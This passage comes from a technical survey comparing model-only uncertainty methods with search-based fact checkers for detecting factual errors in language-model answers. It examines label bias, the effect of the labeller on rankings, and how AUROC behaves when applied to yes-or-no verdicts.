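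The third term is hard to compute, so Lymperopoulos and Sarathy drop it when the answer depends strongly on the document and largely reveals which document the system used. If two pages give the same date, this shortcut fails, because the answer is certain but the first two terms still add up to 0.69.

The choice between these systems also changes the error rate. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking, released in August 2025, had a hallucination rate on FActScore's biographies of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it. On two sets of LongFact prompts, browsing lowered the rate from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8%. OpenAI still found 4.5% of the model's claims incorrect in ordinary use with browsing. Retrieval doesn't always help. In *URAG* (2026), a retrieval method called Fusion raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 69% on scientific claims but lowered it from 88% to 86% on a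 programming dataset.

Developers differ in whether they let a model search during testing. OpenAI compared its ChatGPT agent, which can always browse, with an earlier model, o3, with browsing on, and noted that o3's previously published figures came from tests without browsing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes three factual benchmarks run without search or other tools. On one of them, the model answered 60.1% of questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. That error rate is for the model without tools, and an assistant built on it could make fewer or different errors when it searches.

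To apply the exclusion rule, researchers have to specify which system they are evaluating. If the system is the bare model, every retrieved page is external. If it is a model with search, the pages it read while answering are part of the system, and only pages that a detector fetches later are external. Researchers also need to report whether the detector received the original pages and whether the model repeated the search for each new sample. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a semantic entropy of 0 means that every search led to the same answer or only that the model copied one page five times.

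## Do detectors that look things up catch more errors?

In direct comparisons, fact checkers are on average only slightly better than model-only detectors at detecting hallucinations (factual errors, in this section), and on some datasets they are worse, even though they can find evidence that the answering model lacked. However, most of these comparisons use small models and a single, simple search.

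### The same detectors with and without Google

The simplest test is to run a detector twice, changing only whether it has evidence. Ceccarelli and colleagues did this with six detectors, all using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Three were versions of SelfCheckGPT that took five samples and compared the answers using a similarity measure called BERTScore, an entailment classifier or an LLM's judgement. The other three showed the LLM one, five or ten labelled examples and asked it whether the answer was true.

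Each detector judged 100 answers from each of three datasets, and about half of the answers were false. The table shows the percentage each detector judged correctly, first without search results and then with them.

| Detector | FactAlign | FactBench | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 59 → 61 | 61 → 60 | 56 → 59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 67 → 67 | 64 → 69 | 67 → 71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, LLM | 62 → 65 | 57 → 63 | 69 → 68 |
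| One example | 50 → 54 | 62 → 62 | 62 → 63 |
| Five examples | 57 → 55 | 53 → 64 | 56 → 59 |
| Ten examples | 55 → 59 | 59 → 65 | 59 → 62 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 18 pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in three, with a mean gain of 2.8 percentage points. According to the paper's text, no method got worse on FactBench, but the table shows a one-point fall for the BERTScore version.

Most of the individual changes are too small to be strong evidence on their own. On 100 answers, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Using the same answers for both runs removes some of this error, but if the two runs disagreed on 20 answers, the standard error of the difference would still be about 4.5 points. The overall pattern is better evidence. If the 18 pairs were independent, a split as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But the pairs use the same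 300 questions, LLM and search results, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The search was also very basic. The program used only the first Google result and gave the LLM the five 256-character pieces of it closest to the question, which total at most 1,280 characters, or about 200 words. Some websites blocked the program with CAPTCHAs or other defences against bots. Ceccarelli and colleagues suggest that these limits explain the falls, and recommend better queries and more than one result. However, their choice of questions favoured retrieval. They kept only prompts phrased as questions, partly because these suit Google, and left out FELM's mathematics, reasoning and writing tasks.

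Even without Google, these detectors did not rely only on the model that wrote the answers. ChatGPT wrote the answers in FactBench and FELM, while Llama wrote the five answers that SelfCheckGPT compared them with. If ChatGPT gave a true answer that Llama lacked the information to produce, Llama's answers would conflict with it. Search results could then raise accuracy by supplying that information, without catching any of ChatGPT's confident errors.

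### Claim-conditioned probability against FActScore

In an earlier comparison, a model-only method called claim-conditioned probability (CCP) did slightly better. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) introduced CCP, later a baseline in the FRANQ experiments, in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. They observe that a model can be unsure of its next word because it is unsure what to mention next, how to phrase it, or which fact is right. Only the last kind of uncertainty is a sign of a factual error, so CCP tries to remove the other two.

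For each word in a claim, the method takes the ten words to which the model gave the highest probability. It substitutes each one into the claim so far, and a small classifier compares the result with the original. An alternative that entails the original has the same meaning. One that contradicts it gives a different value for the same type of fact. Anything else probably begins a different claim, and CCP ignores it. For a word x_j with alternatives x_j^k, which include the word itself:

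$$CCP(x_j)=\frac{\sum_{k:\,\text{entails}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k:\,\text{entails or contradicts}}P(x_j^k\mid x_{<j})}$$

The uncertainty of the claim is one minus the product of these values over its words. Function words such as "in" count as 1.

Suppose that after "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in", a model gives "2023" a probability of 0.30, "2020" 0.15, "2021" 0.05 and "Connecticut" 0.25. The CCP of "2023" is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, because CCP excludes "Connecticut", which is a place rather than a year. CCP cannot detect confident errors either. If the model gave "2023" 0.70 and "Connecticut" 0.30, the CCP would be 1 and the uncertainty 0, even though the year is wrong.

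Fadeeva and colleagues compared CCP with FActScore on 100 claims from biographies written by Vicuna 13B, an open model. In what the paper calls a human evaluation, two annotators checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia article, and a claim counted as supported only if both said it was. Measured against these labels, AUROC was 0.78 for CCP, 0.72 for FActScore, 0.69 for token entropy and 0.68 for P(True).

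Fadeeva and colleagues fairly describe CCP as competitive with FActScore, but the result doesn't show that it is better. Only about 30 of the claims were unsupported, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.05. The sample also seems to have been easy for CCP. With FActScore's verdicts as the labels, CCP scored 0.74 in this comparison but only 0.66 on all 3,617 of Vicuna's claims. On human-labelled biographies in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.68.

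Some of FActScore's mistakes came from misreading available evidence. It rejected the claim that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute, although Wikipedia says he directed the Max Planck Institute for Physics and Astrophysics. It accepted "Van Gogh was a pastor", although the article says only that he prepared for a theology entrance exam and failed it. CCP also misjudged both claims, giving the true one an uncertainty of 1.0 and the false one 0.14.

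Later results were also mixed. In the FRANQ experiments, AlignScore, which reads the retrieved passages, was better than CCP at finding false claims on two of the four models and worse on the other two.

### One search-based check in TruthTorchLM

The evaluation of TruthTorchLM by Yaldiz and colleagues includes only one detector that consults external sources, GoogleSearchCheck, and reports its results only on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The library also includes MiniCheck, a document checker, but the evaluation reports no results for it. The table compares GoogleSearchCheck with three of the model-only methods.

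| Detector | Llama-3 8B, AUROC | Llama-3 8B, PRR | GPT-4o-mini, AUROC | GPT-4o-mini, PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleSearchCheck | 0.672 | 0.470 | 0.779 | 0.673 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.652 | 0.813 | 0.673 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.836 | 0.740 |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.766 |

The search check ranked 13th of 16 detectors on Llama's answers by both AUROC and PRR. On GPT-4o-mini's answers, it ranked ninth of 13 by AUROC but tied for fourth by PRR. Its rank therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

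Model-only detectors do less well on biographies, so a search had more room to help there, but Yaldiz and colleagues report no biography result for GoogleSearchCheck. The table is evidence against one search pipeline on one set of trivia questions, which isn't enough to judge looking things up in general.

### Twelve comparisons on the same answers

Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, tested 13 model-only detectors and four fact checkers on answers from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. The models answered 500 questions from each of six question sets. A larger Qwen model labelled the answers using the reference answers and supporting documents. Four students checked 1,602 of the labels and agreed with 97% of the "hallucination" labels and 99% of the others.

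The fact checkers had to find their own evidence by keyword search in a copy of Wikipedia, because they did not receive the supporting documents. Two used an LLM to judge the answer, and two used BERT, a small language model trained for the task. One checker of each type searched with the question alone, and the other with both the question and the answer.

The best model-only detector beat the best fact checker in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set. That comparison favours the model-only side, because the best of 13 detectors is more likely to have scored well partly by chance than the best of four. The next table therefore compares individual detectors by AUROC. The entropy column shows a length-adjusted score based on token probabilities. Both fact checkers in the table searched with the question and answer together.

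| Answering model | Question set | Entropy | BERT checker | LLM checker | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2WikiMultiHopQA, bridge | 0.699 | 0.636 | 0.535 | 0.703 |
| Llama | 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.571 | 0.818 |
| Llama | HotpotQA, comparison | 0.754 | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.799 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 0.737 | 0.617 | 0.754 | 0.788 |
| Llama | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.814 | 0.487 | 0.809 |
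| Llama | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.825 |
| Qwen | 2WikiMultiHopQA, bridge | 0.495 | 0.509 | 0.505 | 0.496 |
| Qwen | 2WikiMultiHopQA, comparison | 0.739 | 0.637 | 0.588 | 0.724 |
| Qwen | HotpotQA, comparison | 0.721 | 0.699 | 0.769 | 0.749 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 0.682 | 0.629 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
| Qwen | PopQA | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.683 | 0.810 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 0.702 | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
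| Mean | | 0.688 | 0.690 | 0.651 | 0.758 |

The entropy score and the BERT checker have the highest averages in their groups, and those averages are almost identical. But they often do well on different questions. On Llama's answers to PopQA, the BERT checker leads by 0.23, while on Natural Questions it trails by 0.12.

The pipeline in the last column combines the LLM checker with the entropy score. The checker classifies each answer as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence, and the pipeline uses the entropy score only when the evidence is insufficient. It beats both of its components in nine of the 12 rows. Model-only methods did best on Qwen's answers to PopQA and to the 2WikiMultiHopQA comparison questions, although Su and colleagues describe hybrids as consistently the best.

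Su and colleagues also measured how often one detector is right when another is wrong. The average was 63% when a model-only detector was paired with a fact checker, and about 50% when both detectors were of the same type. They conclude that the two approaches have largely distinct failures. But if two detectors made mistakes independently, each would be right on the other's mistakes about as often as it is right in general, so the 63% need not mean that either approach is especially accurate where the other fails. Combining them would be worthwhile even if their mistakes were merely independent.

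Some of Su and colleagues' results for model-only detectors look suspiciously poor. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.528 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 0.799 that Yaldiz and colleagues found for Llama-3 8B. P(True) scored 0.394, compared with 0.727. The slight difference in model is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Differences in implementation, or in answer length and style, seem more likely. Su and colleagues may therefore have underestimated what model-only detectors can do.

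*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688, followed by agreement between samples at 0.638. Retrieval-based verification, semantic entropy and an LLM judge all tended to give higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The share of hallucinated answers differed by a factor of 37 between subject areas, which can distort an AUROC pooled across them. If a detector gives higher scores in a subject where most answers are right, its pooled AUROC can be below chance even when it works within each subject. Because the models were so small, the reversal is weak evidence about search-based checking in general.

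### Errors that each approach misses

Model-only detectors miss many confident errors, including falsehoods that models repeat from their training data, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Detectors can also miss errors because of how they handle claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version of semantic entropy that draws 25 new answers and sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy across those three groups. If all 25 answers contradict the claim, the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 supported it, whereas SelfCheckGPT would give the two cases opposite scores.

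Su and colleagues also found false alarms caused by wording. Asked who directed the 1939 western *Stagecoach*, a model correctly answered John Ford and added a sentence about the film's reputation. The detector flagged the answer because the model could have phrased it in many ways. It did not flag "There are 50 states in the United States". CCP and semantic entropy are meant to avoid such false alarms.

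When a search fails, a fact checker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a model correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*. The search found no passage about her, and the checker called the answer a hallucination. In another, a model credited the theme from the television series *S.W.A.T.* to the wrong composers. The search again found nothing relevant, but the checker accepted the answer. It reached the right verdict in both cases once it had a passage with the answer.

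Adding the model's answer to the search query can help, because the query then contains names that a relevant page is likely to mention. Su and colleagues report that this improved results on most datasets. In their table, it raised the AUROC in 15 of 24 comparisons, nine for the LLM checker and six for the BERT checker. But a false answer may direct the search to pages about the wrong person.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2025) lists other weaknesses of retrieval, including gaps in the document collection and facts that are new or have changed. A copy of Wikipedia from 2019 could not confirm that Teixeira became a citizen in 2020. An old page can also make a checker reject a true answer, for example by naming an office-holder who has since been replaced. Fadeeva and colleagues warn that CCP, too, is of little use for claims about events after the model's training data ends. A live search can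 find a correction only if someone has published it and the program can open the page.

These limits should matter less for a detector like SAFE, which can search again when its first attempt fails. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025) describes SAFE as an LLM agent that splits a long answer into individual facts and repeatedly issues search queries for them. Yaldiz and colleagues used SAFE to label the biographies in their study, so they did not test it as a competing detector.

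A stronger model with web search, Claude 4 Sonnet, had an AUROC of about 0.82 as a yes-or-no detector on the planted-error test by Obeso and colleagues. The errors were in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, so the evidence should have been fairly easy to find. No model had made the errors itself, so there are no model-only scores to compare with Claude's.

Tests of model-only detectors have covered newer models without comparing these detectors to ones that look things up. Villani and colleagues ran their entropy-based detector on ten models, including GPT-4.1, and eight question sets. They sort existing detectors into three families, which use the model's probabilities, agreement between its answers, or its evaluation of itself, and none of these families looks anything up.

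## What if the labels come from the detector's own source?

The labels used to score detectors on long answers often come from a program that searches the web, and some of these labels are wrong. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the program is scored as correct when it does, which can favour fact checkers over uncertainty estimation (UE). In this section, "hallucination" means a factual error.

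### SAFE as the labeller

Bakman and colleagues tested UE methods on long answers to 50 biography questions and 50 LongFact questions on subjects such as chemistry and gaming. The answers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini contained 5,883 claims in total. The researchers labeled each claim with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which searches Google for passages about the claim and has an LLM judge whether they support it. They counted supported claims as correct and unsupported ones as incorrect.

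According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version of SAFE used GPT-3.5-turbo. Bakman and colleagues kept the default prompts and settings but used GPT-4o-mini. They do not report how often the resulting labels were wrong, and an error rate measured with GPT-3.5-turbo might not apply to their version. Comparable labellers make many mistakes. In the FRANQ experiments, GPT-4o with web search mislabelled about 22% of Llama 3B's claims, and a human annotator disagreed with Claude 4 Sonnet's search-based labels on 16% of 50 entities.

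If Google's top results wrongly said that Glover Teixeira became a citizen in 2023, SAFE would label "2023" correct. A Google-based fact checker entered in this test would find the same pages, pass the claim and be scored as right, while a detector that flagged the date would be scored as wrong. If SAFE and the fact checker both use GPT-4o-mini, they may also misread the same extract in the same way. SAFE itself, if entered as a detector, would get a nearly perfect score no matter how many of its labels were false.

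Bakman and colleagues tested no search-based detectors, so this problem doesn't affect their results. The need to keep detectors independent of the labels is a better reason to leave fact checkers out of such a test than the meaning of "uncertainty", but it applies only when the labels come from a search.

Model-only detectors can share errors with the labeller too. GPT-4o-mini wrote half of the answers in this test and also judged them. When the search results are inconclusive, it may accept a false claim that matches its own memory, and P(True) would be high for the same reason. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that using one model as both judge and detector could inflate the detector's results, although they expect the effect to be limited because such errors are relatively rare.

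### How much shared errors are worth

Suppose a labeller gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. Two detectors each judge 800 claims correctly. One makes its mistakes independently of the labeller, and the other makes all 100 of the labeller's mistakes plus 100 of its own.

| Detector | Both right | Only detector right | Only labeller right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 74% |
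| Shared errors | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

The detectors are equally accurate, but their benchmark scores differ by 16 percentage points. A detector with independent errors would have to be right on every claim to score 90%.

If d is the detector's error rate, e the labeller's, and s the share of claims that both get wrong, then

$$\text{agreement}=1-d-e+2s$$

The detector's true accuracy can differ from its agreement with the labels by at most e, but e alone doesn't determine that accuracy because s can vary. If the labeller is wrong 10% of the time, a detector with 90% agreement has a true accuracy between 80% and 100%, and one with 74% agreement has a true accuracy between 64% and 84%. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the benchmark which detector is better. Without information about shared errors, we can be sure of a ranking only if the gap in agreement is more than twice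 the labeller's error rate.

AUROC has the same weakness. Santilli and colleagues distinguish label errors that are independent of the uncertainty scores from errors that correlate with them. They call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" in the independent case, though they also note that it can move towards 0.5. If the errors depend only on whether a claim is true, the average effect is

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(\alpha+\beta-1)(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)$$

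where α is the share of claims labelled false that really are false, and β the share labelled true that really are true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the labeller is wrong on 10% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It labels 180 claims false, and only 90 of them are. A true AUROC of 0.80 then becomes 0.65, and 0.70 becomes 0.60. The order survives, but the gap is halved.

Bakman and colleagues found that UE methods did worse on long answers than on short ones. Some of this difference could be due to the labels, because those for short answers came from comparison with reference answers, which is probably more reliable than a web search.

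Label errors that correlate with the scores can also change the detectors' ranking. Santilli and colleagues conclude that any bias shared by the labels and a detector distorts the comparison, whatever the source of the bias.

### Wikipedia labels in FactAlign

Ceccarelli and colleagues compared detectors with and without Google on three test sets, one of which has labels based on Wikipedia. Huang and Chen (2024) created the labeling method in *FactAlign* to train models to write more factual long answers. GPT-3.5-turbo checks each statement in an answer against passages from a copy of Wikipedia dated 20 December 2021. Huang and Chen say the result shows whether Wikipedia supports the statement, "not whether it is globally true".

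A true statement missing from that copy of Wikipedia is therefore labelled "false". A fact checker that uses the same copy is marked correct for rejecting the statement, while semantic entropy is marked wrong for accepting it. These labels favour detectors that use Wikipedia, especially those that use the same version.

Labels drawn from Wikipedia could help or hurt a detector that uses live Google search. The first result may be a Wikipedia page, or it may confirm something that Wikipedia omits, in which case the label counts against the search. Adding Google raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on FactAlign, compared with 4.5 on FactBench and 2.2 on FELM, so there is no sign that FactAlign's Wikipedia labels gave the search a large advantage.

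Huang and Chen compared their labeller with SAFE and found correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported statements and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. These correlations are between counts rather than verdicts on individual statements, so two labellers could each reject five statements in an answer without rejecting any of the same ones. Longer answers also tend to contain more statements of both kinds, which raises the correlations.

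The label for a whole answer has a further problem. If p is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports and |A| is the number of statements, Huang and Chen compute

$$F_1@100=\frac{2pr}{p+r},\qquad r=\min\left(1,\frac{|A|}{100}\right)$$

and accept the answer if the result is above 0.75. An answer with 50 statements, all supported, scores 0.67 and fails. An answer with 100 statements, 39 of them unsupported, scores 0.76 and passes. This makes sense for training a model to be informative, but not for deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination.

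Ceccarelli and colleagues describe a different rule, in which at least 75% of an answer's sentences must be fully supported. But the name of the dataset they downloaded contains "f1_0.75", which suggests its labels use the F1 rule. If so, a detector can lose credit for correctly passing a short, accurate answer.

### Questions chosen for disagreement in HaluEval

The choice of questions can also bias a comparison, even if every label is right. According to Ceccarelli and colleagues, HaluEval gave each of 52,000 prompts to ChatGPT three times and kept the 5,000 prompts whose answers were least similar. It then collected new answers to those prompts and had people label them. Most of FactBench's 4,835 answers must come from HaluEval, because the other two sources could supply fewer than 900.

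SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use disagreement between answers as their signal. Suppose 1,000 prompts have the following invented results, and a benchmark keeps only the prompts with medium or high disagreement.

| Disagreement | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 50 |
| Medium | 150 | 50 |
| High | 50 | 100 |

Disagreement has an AUROC of 0.79 on all 1,000 prompts but 0.71 on the 350 that the benchmark keeps, because the benchmark removes most of the right answers that are easy to recognise from disagreement. A fact checker whose mistakes are unrelated to disagreement would have the same AUROC on both sets.

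The selection also removes the 50 wrong answers with low disagreement, which are the confident errors. If there had been 300 of them, the consistency method's AUROC would have been 0.56 on the full set and still 0.71 on the selection, so the same filter would have helped it. Whether the filter helps or hurts consistency methods depends on how common confident errors are. If most consistent answers are right, as they probably are with ChatGPT on ordinary questions, the filter hurts consistency methods. It also leaves out the errors that a fact checker is best placed to catch.

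The effect on Ceccarelli and colleagues' comparison is probably weaker than in this example, because ChatGPT's disagreement determined which questions were selected, but SelfCheckGPT compared Llama's answers. The two models may be inconsistent on different questions.

### Labels that change the ranking of UE methods

Even when every detector is model-only, the choice of labeller can change which one ranks first. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty estimation methods on four datasets and four models, using seven ways to decide whether an answer was correct. The ranking changed with the labelling method, partly because of answer length.

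Many studies label short answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. Its F1 version penalises extra words. If the reference is "2020", the answer "2020" scores 1, but "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2020" scores only 0.22 and counts as wrong under the common cut-off of 0.3. If the reference is "November 2020", the false answer "November 2023" scores 0.5 and counts as right.

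Some uncertainty scores depend on length too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and an eight-token answer 0.43. The method therefore gives the longer answer a higher uncertainty score. When ROUGE-L marks a correct long answer wrong, the benchmark counts that high score as a successful detection.

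Santilli and colleagues had four annotators label each of 450 answers. LLM judges given the reference answer agreed most closely with the annotators. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real UE methods under several of the automatic measures, but ranked last when LLM judges supplied the labels.

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured the change by scoring six detectors against ROUGE-L labels and again against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which saw the reference answers. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. Perplexity is a score based on average token probability, and Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal states are.

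| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity falls from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 26.8 points, or 31% of the original score. The paper's abstract reports this as the largest drop, at 45.9%, a figure that comes from dividing by the lower score. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, the new labels raised semantic entropy's score from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity's from 0.733 to 0.789, although the paper describes steep drops "across all methods".

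The LLM judge's new labels are better than ROUGE-L's but still unreliable. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled as hallucinations. Both figures would probably be higher in a sample not selected for disagreement, but the judge still labelled many correct answers as hallucinations.

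Janiak and colleagues disagree with Santilli and colleagues about what an answer's length indicates. In their tests with LLM-judge labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, behind semantic entropy at 0.732 but ahead of the other detectors. On this evidence, long answers are wrong more often, so a detector that responds to length is using real information about correctness. The two papers used different models and prompts, so length may predict errors only in some settings. Researchers need labels that do not depend on length to find out.

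### Would atomic fact verification solve the problem?

For open-ended text, researchers often have another fallible model decide what is correct. Chen and colleagues call this lack of a reliable standard the "judge problem" and propose two remedies.

One option is to test every method first on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a fixed result and programs that a computer can run. These labels need no LLM, which removes the shared errors described above, as long as the answer key is right and the tests for the programs are thorough. But such tasks are a poor test of web search, because there is usually no page to find. A method that does well on mathematics may also do badly on biographies.

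For open-ended answers, Chen and colleagues recommend atomic fact verification, checking each claim against search engines, databases and other outside authorities. They propose it as an alternative to having one LLM grade another, which they consider circular. SAFE already works much this way, yet it uses an LLM to read the evidence and give the verdict. Having evidence makes the verdict depend less on the LLM's memory, but the LLM can still misread that evidence.

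The proposal works better for comparing model-only detectors with each other than for comparing them with fact checkers. When the labels come from search engines, a fact checker that uses the same engines has an advantage that Chen and colleagues do not discuss.

Search-based labels can also hide some confident errors, because language models and search-based labellers both rely on web pages. If many sites wrongly give 2023 as the year of Teixeira's citizenship, a model may repeat that date every time, and the labeller may find the same sites and mark it correct. The evaluation then counts semantic entropy's low uncertainty score as correct, even though the answer is false. Atomic fact verification would catch errors that the web contradicts, but not those that the model learned from mistakes still common on the web.

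### Better labels

Human annotators are expensive, but they can avoid a program's misreadings. They don't remove the problem, though, if they use the same source as the detector. In the comparison of claim-conditioned probability with FActScore, people checked the claims against Wikipedia, which FActScore also consults. FActScore got no credit for misreading an article. But if an article was wrong or incomplete, the annotators and FActScore could make the same mistake.

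Researchers can instead use separate sources for the labeller and the detector, as Su and colleagues did when they withheld the labeller's documents from their fact checkers. The two should preferably also use different LLMs. But separate sources are not always independent, since one website may have copied its dates from another.

The third option is to keep the automatic labels and measure their errors. People would check a random sample of claims, and researchers would score every detector against their labels. With 200 claims, the measured accuracy of a detector that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 2.8 points, which is small enough to show that a score of 90% against the automatic labels is too high. The labeller's overall error rate would not be enough, because researchers could not tell from it which detectors make the same errors.

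The sample should include claims that the labeller accepted. The recheck in the FRANQ experiments left these out, so it corrected many false alarms but could not catch false claims that GPT-4o had accepted because a web page repeated them.

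## How can the two kinds of detector be compared fairly?

Even perfect labels would not make a comparison fair. A search-based checker and an uncertainty estimation (UE) method may use different information, give different kinds of output and cost very different amounts to run. How much these differences matter depends on what researchers want to find out, such as how well a signal reflects the model's uncertainty, or which system detects the most hallucinations (factual errors, in this section) on a given budget.

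### Reading the model or catching errors

Detectors should not have access to outside evidence in a test of how much information about errors they can get from the model itself. Suppose researchers compare a new hidden-state method with token probability on the same answers from the same model. If neither method uses labelled training data, a higher AUROC for the new method means that it extracted more information about errors from the model. If it could also search Google, the advantage might come from a web page. The exclusion rule of Bakman and colleagues suits this kind of test.

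A fair test also has to compute uncertainty from the model that wrote the answers. Fadeeva and colleagues criticise earlier work that had GPT-3 write biographies but computed uncertainty with a different model as a proxy. The proxy may assign a low probability to a sentence to which GPT-3 assigned a high one, and the score then doesn't measure GPT-3's uncertainty. In their own tests, they used the probabilities from the same model that wrote each biography.

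An editor who wants to check biographies before printing them, by contrast, needs to know how many false claims a system catches, how many true ones it flags, and what it costs, regardless of whether its warnings come from a hidden state or from Wikipedia. A benchmark without fact checkers can mislead the editor, because the best UE method in the table may be worse than a search that was left out. Bakman and colleagues study practical matters such as cut-offs, typing errors and long answers. Their results can help someone choose among 19 UE methods, but not decide between UE and a search.

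### The same information

If semantic entropy uses only the model's own knowledge and a checker uses Google results, a comparison between them reflects differences in both their evidence and how they use it. Running each detector with and without the search results separates these two effects.

| | No documents | The same documents |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | samples written from memory | samples written with the documents in the input |
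| LLM checker | judges the claim from memory | judges the claim against the documents |

The difference between columns shows what the evidence adds, and the difference between rows shows which procedure makes better use of the same information.

Ceccarelli and colleagues came close to this design when they ran six detectors with and without search results. When they had the LLM judge an answer directly, they instructed it to rely on its own knowledge if the retrieved text was empty or useless. Without that instruction, the LLM might have rejected a true answer just because a blocked website left the answer without support.

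Giving documents to a UE method changes the system whose uncertainty it measures, as with retrieval-augmented generation. The right-hand column therefore helps the editor but is weak evidence of what the model can do from memory. Researchers should also save the retrieved pages, because a live search may return different ones later.

### Verdicts and graded scores

Fact checkers often return a yes-or-no verdict, while most uncertainty estimation methods return a graded score. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, points out that AUC can mislead when applied to a yes-or-no predictor, because it summarises performance across many thresholds and such a predictor has only one.

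Suppose a checker flags 80% of false claims, its true positive rate (TPR), and 10% of true claims, its false positive rate (FPR). For a randomly chosen false claim and true claim, it flags only the false one with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It gives both the same verdict with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85. In general, for a verdict,

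$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

Moving the cut-off on a graded score traces a curve of TPR against FPR. A verdict gives only one point, so its curve is two straight lines that meet there. If the checker catches 80% of false claims and flags 10% of true ones, the area under those lines, its AUROC, is 0.85. A graded score with a concave curve (one that never bends upwards) through the same point has an AUROC of at least 0.85, because its curve lies on or above the lines. If its scores for true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.93. The graded detector then scores well ahead on the benchmark, although both detectors have the same TPR and FPR at that point.

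This may explain why claim-conditioned probability (CCP) beat FActScore on human-checked biographies. CCP's AUROC of 0.78 came from a graded score, while FActScore's 0.72 came from verdicts of "supported" or "not supported". If CCP's scores followed the same kind of bell curves, converting them to verdicts at the best cut-off would lower its AUROC to 0.71.

The search check in TruthTorchLM may have the same problem. Yaldiz and colleagues describe every method in the library as returning a number, but FacTool, the source of the check, marks claims as true or false. If the check does too, its AUROC of 0.779 on GPT-4o-mini's answers corresponds to about 0.86 for a graded score. That would be slightly above the 0.852 of the best model-only detector. On Llama's answers, the same conversion raises 0.672 to only 0.74, still below semantic entropy's 0.799.

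Researchers can avoid the problem by making the outputs alike. A checker can report the probability that its LLM assigns to "False" instead of just a verdict. If that is impossible, researchers can choose a cut-off at which the UE method flags the same share of true claims as the checker, then compare how many false claims each flags.

Ceccarelli and colleagues turned SelfCheckGPT's scores into verdicts and reported accuracy. Two of their three test sets contained 50 true and 50 false answers. On a balanced set like this, accuracy equals the AUROC of the verdicts, so their 71% accuracy on one of them is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71. But a balanced set makes flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. The checker with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 would be right in 89% of its flags on a balanced set, and in 68% on the full FactBench collection, where about 21% of the answers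 are false.

### Cut-offs and settings

Turning a UE score into a verdict requires a cut-off chosen on labelled answers. A fact checker outputs a verdict directly, but its LLM may be too strict or too lenient, and the same labelled answers could help correct that.

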